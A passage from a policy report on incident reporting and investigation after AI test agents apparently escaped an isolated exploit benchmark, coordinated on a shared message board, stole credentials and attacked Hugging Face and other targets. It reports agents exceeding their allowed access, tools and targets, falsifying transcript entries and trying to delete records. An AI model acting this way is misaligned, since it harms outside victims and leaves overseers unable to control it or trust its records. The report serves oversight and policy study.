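|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 7 days | Staff notice the activity, 28 July | Public report, 4 August |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | First commands on its machines, 11 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July |
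| Philadelphia police | 72 days | False tip, 18 July | End of the period in which it went undetected, about 28 September |
| Australian Medicare website | 84 days | Intrusion, 18 June | OpenAI notifies Australia, about 10 September |
| Google's Gemini | About 4 months | Three companies breached, May | Google confirms the breaches |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | About 7 months | Break-in, January | Anthropic discovers it, August |

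The figures for Philadelphia, Medicare and Google come from a TechRadar opinion piece by a security company executive, and the two approximate dates are calculated from his totals. They are plausible, and a notice on 10 September would fit with the Australian Signals Directorate contacting OpenAI's staff six days later. The figures of 84 and 72 days still need to be confirmed from the companies' own records.

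Most of the time in these delays passed before the operator knew about the incident, so a shorter deadline would have made less difference than the delays suggest. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic reported publicly after 83 days, but nobody noticed the tip until 72 days had passed.

The Medicare case is the main exception. OpenAI found the intrusion in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, and told Australia 10 to 40 days later. Under a duty to notify the victim within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have been told 7 to 37 days sooner, but still at least 47 days after the intrusion.

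A duty to report that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. New York's deadline can start when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, which helps when its staff can already see the signs, but not when the evidence is somewhere in millions of unread transcripts. To shorten those delays, a rule would have to require monitoring during the tests or regular searches afterwards.

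The kind of event that triggers a report may matter more than the deadline. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff worked out that agents were using a shared server to exchange messages and reach other parts of its network. This was probably already a control incident, although it had not affected Hugging Face. If a law had required OpenAI to report it within 72 hours, the government would have known by 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's machines. An official might then have asked why the test was still running, or might have filed the report and done nothing. A law that required reports only after serious harm could not have produced any warning.

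### Voluntary or mandatory reporting

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs channels for AI companies to share information about threats and weaknesses. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, describes the forum's approach. It warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, and assuming that a mandate can replace the ability to respond.

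The events of July lend some support to the warning about deadlines. Anthropic's first account of its incidents was partly wrong, and OpenAI's first account oversimplified the motive for the attack on Hugging Face. A legal deadline might have produced more reports with errors like these, and officials might have acted on them.

A first report does not have to explain the cause. The proposed critical-infrastructure rule requires supplemental reports when an organisation learns something new, and the EU code also separates an initial report from later ones. OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on 20 July was useful even though OpenAI knew very little about why its agents had acted as they did. Hugging Face mainly needed to know whose agents they were and which credentials they had taken.

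The concern that companies could trigger a legal duty by accident is more convincing. Engineers at one company may tell a rival about a strange event before they know whether it matters. If talking to a rival could start a 72-hour reporting deadline, the company's lawyers would probably forbid such conversations. A law could avoid this by protecting them, or by starting the 72 hours only when a company has good reason to think an incident has occurred.

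Voluntary guidance can also be published faster. The agencies published their practices about three months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The critical-infrastructure law dates from March 2022 and still had no final rule in November 2026, partly because organisations complained about the burden and unclear definitions. AI changes quickly, so a rule with a similar delay might describe systems that are no longer in use.

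A government office could read a report on each of the 80-odd losses of control cited in California's lawsuit, and would learn more from them than from one report about a catastrophe. A broad duty therefore need not overwhelm the government with trivial reports, which is another common objection to it. Near misses would be far more numerous, so it makes sense to collect them in a shorter form or in batches.

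Small organisations would find reporting harder. Eurasia Review warns that only the largest laboratories might be able to afford independent evaluations, protected logs and careful reports, and proposes common templates and narrow disclosure rules to help. It also proposes that countries agree on a short standard record for near misses, which would not require identical laws. At present, one company may call an event a safety anomaly while another calls a similar one a cyber incident, so nobody can count them together.

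The main argument for a mandate is that a voluntary system depends most on the companies with the least to gain from it. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute have published a good deal that no law clearly required, so they are poor evidence of what a less open company would do. Outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company has had no incidents or has kept them private. A mandate helps only if someone can check compliance, but it at least makes it legally risky not to report an incident.

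Congress has so far considered a narrower duty. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would make the Pentagon's big AI suppliers report security incidents within 72 hours. Whether the bill would have covered the July attack depends on what "security incident" means, and on whether a company must report attacks by its own agent or only attacks against itself.

In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. This is a sensible way to resolve much of the dispute. A warning to a victim is urgent and needs few details, so it suits a deadline of hours or days. A report meant to help other developers avoid the same failure needs a good explanation, so its deadline can be weeks. The case for a mandate is strongest for warnings, because victims who haven't been told can't protect themselves, and the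 company can usually warn them without revealing much about its model.

### What affected parties get from the practices

The TechRadar article's main complaint is that the October practices leave out the victims. It says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by AI agents between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, but none of the affected organisations was doing either at the time.

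This description fits the intended readers but not quite the contents, since Practice 8 is for affected parties. A laboratory that followed it would give them information they could not get any other way. Starting with the laboratories is also reasonable, because only they can stop a test. If the agents had never got out, Hugging Face would have had little use for a victims' guide on 11 July.

The criticism is stronger about what happens after the notice arrives. According to the article, the practices call for a laboratory to revoke only the credentials "under the organization's control", so affected parties have to find and revoke everything the agent obtained or created in their own systems. They may also have little time to save evidence, because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. If Services Australia had done so, a notice on day 84 would have left it six days to save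 the first records of the intrusion.

The exclusion of hijacked agents is useful to a developer that wants to know why its agent misbehaved, but less useful to a victim. A company with stolen credentials has to replace them whether or not an attacker planted the instruction the agent followed. The article advises victims to treat the event as an ordinary intrusion and report it to CISA, the police and the platforms involved. Victims could enter much of that information in CISA's new reporting form, which MeriTalk says covers malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats. An organisation that has just found an intruder in its network often can't report more than this.

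Contracts could settle some of the remaining questions. Participants in the NIST workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A hospital that buys an agent, for example, could require the vendor to report problems within a day. But the operator of a public website doesn't have a contract with every company whose agents might visit it. Most of the people affected in 2026 had no contract with the company whose agent affected them, so only a law could give them a right to be notified.

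NIST plans to extend its general incident-response guide, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. It will also examine how organisations should report AI incidents and share information about them. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency has set no deadlines for this work.

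## What evidence an incident report needs

Hugging Face could have used CISA's new reporting form to describe quite well what happened in the July attack, but not why it happened. According to MeriTalk, the form now uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, so that CISA can compare reports and notice when several victims describe the same campaign. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. But nothing in that list of actions showed that the agents had come from a test, or that many of them had tasks with no solution.

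### What an ordinary security report leaves out

A security report normally records which systems an intruder entered, how they got in and what they took. When an AI agent causes the harm, investigators also need to know what the operator asked the agent to do, what the operator allowed it to do, what information it had and why it chose its steps.

In the Medicare case, for example, a list of the files the agent read would look the same whether OpenAI had asked the agent for statistics or an attacker had hijacked it.

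ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop thought ordinary tools for monitoring networks, devices and accounts may miss planted instructions, changes in a model's behaviour and an agent's unauthorised actions. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, says that an organisation that cannot observe why an AI system made a decision may misjudge how far an incident has spread, and then shut down far more than it needs to.

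### A reporting scheme from 23 experts

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) propose what a report about an agent should contain. Two of them edited the paper, drawing on input from 23 experts in universities and industry. Each expert contributed on their own subject, and the paper states that authorship does not imply endorsement of every part, so the proposal is a collection of expert advice rather than an agreed standard.

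The paper intends its description of an agent for cases where an attacker has compromised the agent. But it suggests that the same description could be used for control incidents, which start with the agent itself, and mentions the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as examples.

The scheme has 17 fields, which cover the agent's run, its capabilities and its dealings with other agents. Several fields are paired to compare the design with what happened. A report should give the autonomy the operator planned and the autonomy the agent exercised, the tools available to it and those it used, and the planned and actual arrangement of agents. These pairs are the most useful part of the scheme for uninstructed actions, because such an action often appears as a difference between a pair's two entries.

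The table fills in most of the scheme for the July attack, with some fields combined.

| Field | Entry for the July attack |
|---|---|
| Messages from the user | An ExploitGym task, limited to one specified flaw, with a warning that other routes would fail |
| Reasoning | Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task |
| Outside data | The ExploitGym paper, other agents' messages, exposed credentials |
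| Data read and written | Four private code repositories copied and one altered |
| Autonomy | Planned: choice of steps inside an isolated test. Actual: choice of targets on the internet |
| Tools | Planned: running code and installing packages. Actual: also internet access and a customer's cloud application |
| Identity and credentials | A credential that many workloads shared, and credentials stolen from Hugging Face |
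| Chain of delegation | OpenAI to each agent, then agent to agent |
| Arrangement of agents | Planned: each agent alone. Actual: about 1,200 on a message board |

An incident report needs to include the chain of delegation. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that came, directly or through others, from a single coordinating agent. A report that described only OpenAI's instructions would not show where those 9 agents got part of their work.

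However, the scheme has no separate fields for some of the facts that best explain the attack, including the model version, the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off, whether the task was possible and how the scoring program worked. This is understandable because the scheme is for agents under attack, where the main question is what the attacker did. A form for control incidents should add these fields.

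An operator also has to choose a level of detail for its logs. A log might record only that an agent clicked a certain part of a web page, when the important fact is that it clicked "approve". Pustozerova and colleagues call this a semantic gap and regard closing it as an open research problem.

The paper leaves open what incident reports are for. Engineers want to reproduce an incident, while a court wants proof that nobody has altered the evidence, and these purposes require different records. The paper also leaves open which fields should be compulsory, since a long compulsory form could burden companies so much that it causes new failures. It is also unsettled whether an agent that faithfully carries out a dangerous instruction from a trusted user has caused a security incident.

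Pustozerova and colleagues prefer fixed categories to written accounts in standard reports, because categories reveal less private information and are easier to count. Using only categories in every version of a report would be a mistake, because no list drawn up before July would have included agents that already had the answer but attacked another company to find out how a program would mark it. They also suggest varying the detail according to whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the incident or for a court. This would solve much of the problem, because the confidential versions could include a written explanation.

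### What the federal practices ask operators to keep

A report can include only what the operator has saved. According to the National Law Review, under the October practices, operators should preserve the model's weights and earlier saved versions, the test environment, the network logs, and records of any actions the software refused, as far as an investigation requires. They should also keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct each agent's actions and reasoning.

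Investigators can rerun an incident if they have the model's weights and the environment. Anthropic did this with its own incidents and withdrew part of its first explanation because of the results. A single rerun proves little, because an agent may act differently even in similar conditions.

An incident report needs to include blocked actions, which are easy to overlook because they caused no harm. If an agent failed ten times to reach the internet before succeeding on the eleventh attempt, the failures show that it was looking for a way to connect. They also show when a person could have stopped it.

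The order of events in the July incident matters because a message on the board cannot have persuaded an agent that had already joined the attack. But the transcripts that OpenAI provided had approximate start and end times and no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them, and checked their method against 20 exact times.

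A company may also preserve a model without letting investigators use it. Locking away the July research model was a reasonable safety measure, but a company could let investigators run such a model under supervision on an isolated machine.

### Conflicts with privacy, security and litigation

A complete transcript can contain data that a company would not normally be allowed to keep. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and user data from a real company, so a full record of that run may include a copy of the stolen data. Privacy laws such as the GDPR require organisations to keep no more personal data than they need.

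Deleting records early can destroy evidence before anyone knows it is needed. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require logs to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this may be too short for a compromise that builds up slowly. Anthropic's January break-in, for example, came to light only after about seven months. Pustozerova and colleagues also note that the rules do not specify which details of an agent's tool use or delegation the logs must include.

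The best compromise is probably to separate what a company keeps from what it discloses, as Pustozerova and colleagues recommend. The operator can store the full record under tight restrictions and remove personal data, credentials and working attack methods from the copies it sends out. A report needs to identify which credential an agent used, but it doesn't need to include the credential itself.

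Even a careful reporting system can expose confidential information. Someone might attack a company just so that its compulsory report reveals its secrets. Publishing only totals reduces this risk, but a rival could file several false reports, subtract them from the published total and work out what another company had reported.

A company that expects a lawsuit usually has to suspend its normal deletion schedule and keep anything relevant, but its lawyers may also want to control who sees the investigation. The National Law Review notes that the federal practices do not address privilege, the rule that keeps lawyer-client communications confidential. It advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate.

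Privilege does not normally cover the underlying logs, so this advice would not stop a court from obtaining them. But it could keep the company's own analysis private, and other developers would probably learn more from that analysis than from the logs. One way to reduce the conflict is to follow European aviation rules, which require reporting but remove names and protect the people who report from punishment, so employees have less reason to hide a mistake.

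### How far the records can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those they evaluated. These were all small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out more careful ones. Their automated search also missed several cases that they later noticed themselves.

The records were also incomplete. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the machines that hosted it and could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely to have changed the record much, because they saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed.

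The transcripts were also long, often many millions of tokens each. Even if each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read all 1,300, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, and say that an investigation like this would otherwise have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

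Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

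The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. The October practices recommend that humans verify the key facts and that models from a different family check the analysis. A company may not want to send confidential transcripts to a rival's model, but it could run an open-weight model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did.

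All of this makes the affected party's logs an important check, since neither the agent nor its operator writes them. In TechRadar, the security executive recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence. The executive also points out that a developer can see the commands its agent sent, but only the organisation that received them can see what effect they had.

This check worked on at least one point in July. Hugging Face reported shutting the agents out on 13 July, and the transcripts show that they lost access then. A more useful comparison would match each important action in the transcripts with an entry in the victim's logs. If an action appeared in only one source, investigators would know where to look for a gap or a false record.

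The victim's logs have weaknesses too. An intruder with administrator access might alter them, so the victim should store a copy on a machine the intruder cannot reach. The logs also don't show why an agent acted, which investigators can learn only from the operator's records, even though those are imperfect.

### The METR and Redwood investigation as a model

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR said what a proper investigation would need. The table compares that proposal, as The Decoder describes it, with what the investigators received.

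| What METR called for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, unredacted according to OpenAI, with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations of some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the causes in training were out of scope |
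| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. That question was fair and its answer was useful, but it was also the most likely to direct attention to someone else's work.

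The agreed questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and investigation had worked. The last omission is serious for anyone trying to decide whether OpenAI was careless. Wijk and colleagues could explain what the agents did on 11 July, but they had no mandate to judge the decision to restart the tests.

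OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It used this right to remove some details of how it had trained and used the research model. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and changed the draft's structure, emphasis and tone. A statement at the front of the report says that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. The statement is a good safeguard because readers can at least see where something is missing.

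METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. OpenAI also had to raise the limit on how fast they could use the models, so they could read the evidence only with the company's help.

The investigators acknowledge that METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these considerations affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions. They also argue that outside researchers are most valuable early on, and that OpenAI was very forthcoming and set a strong precedent.

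The best evidence for their view is that OpenAI improved the investigators' access. OpenAI planned a two-day first visit and supplied a selected set of about 285 transcripts. After the investigators wrote in their draft reports that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided another set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. They revised their findings substantially as a result. A company that only wanted a favourable report would have had little reason to give them more access.

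The arrangement is therefore a good model for a quick voluntary investigation of how agents behaved, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether a company acted responsibly, because the company chose which of its own decisions the investigators could examine.

### Whether investigators need legal powers

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that investigators should not need the company's permission. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes them as saying that, as far as they know, everyone who had examined the attack did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand documents and testimony. Aircraft operators must preserve the wreckage and their records for it.

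The proposal includes limits to protect companies. An investigation would start only after a clearly defined trigger and would cover only that incident, and the law would protect some confidential information. The new body could work with outside experts such as METR to make up for the government's lack of technical knowledge.

Dozens of public-interest groups and academics have also asked Congress to investigate, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. A congressional inquiry could question executives, but it would depend on which party controlled Congress and would be a poor substitute for a permanent team that knows how to read transcripts.

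Existing duties to inform investors do not fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that fewer than 2% of the incidents appeared in a filing by the company involved. The companies did not necessarily hide the rest, since they have to disclose only what matters to investors, and harm to an outsider may cost the company nothing.

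OpenAI expanded its voluntary approach in November, announcing that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards. Apollo will work inside the company for four months. But Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and can choose which staff Apollo speaks to. Transluce can see only what OpenAI has approved in advance. These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September.

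A federal investigator could subpoena all 1,300 transcripts, but would still need AI systems to analyse them and would have to check those systems' work. The subpoena would also come too late if the company had already deleted the logs. Congress could require companies to preserve evidence after a serious incident without first creating a new agency, and this requirement would also help courts and victims.
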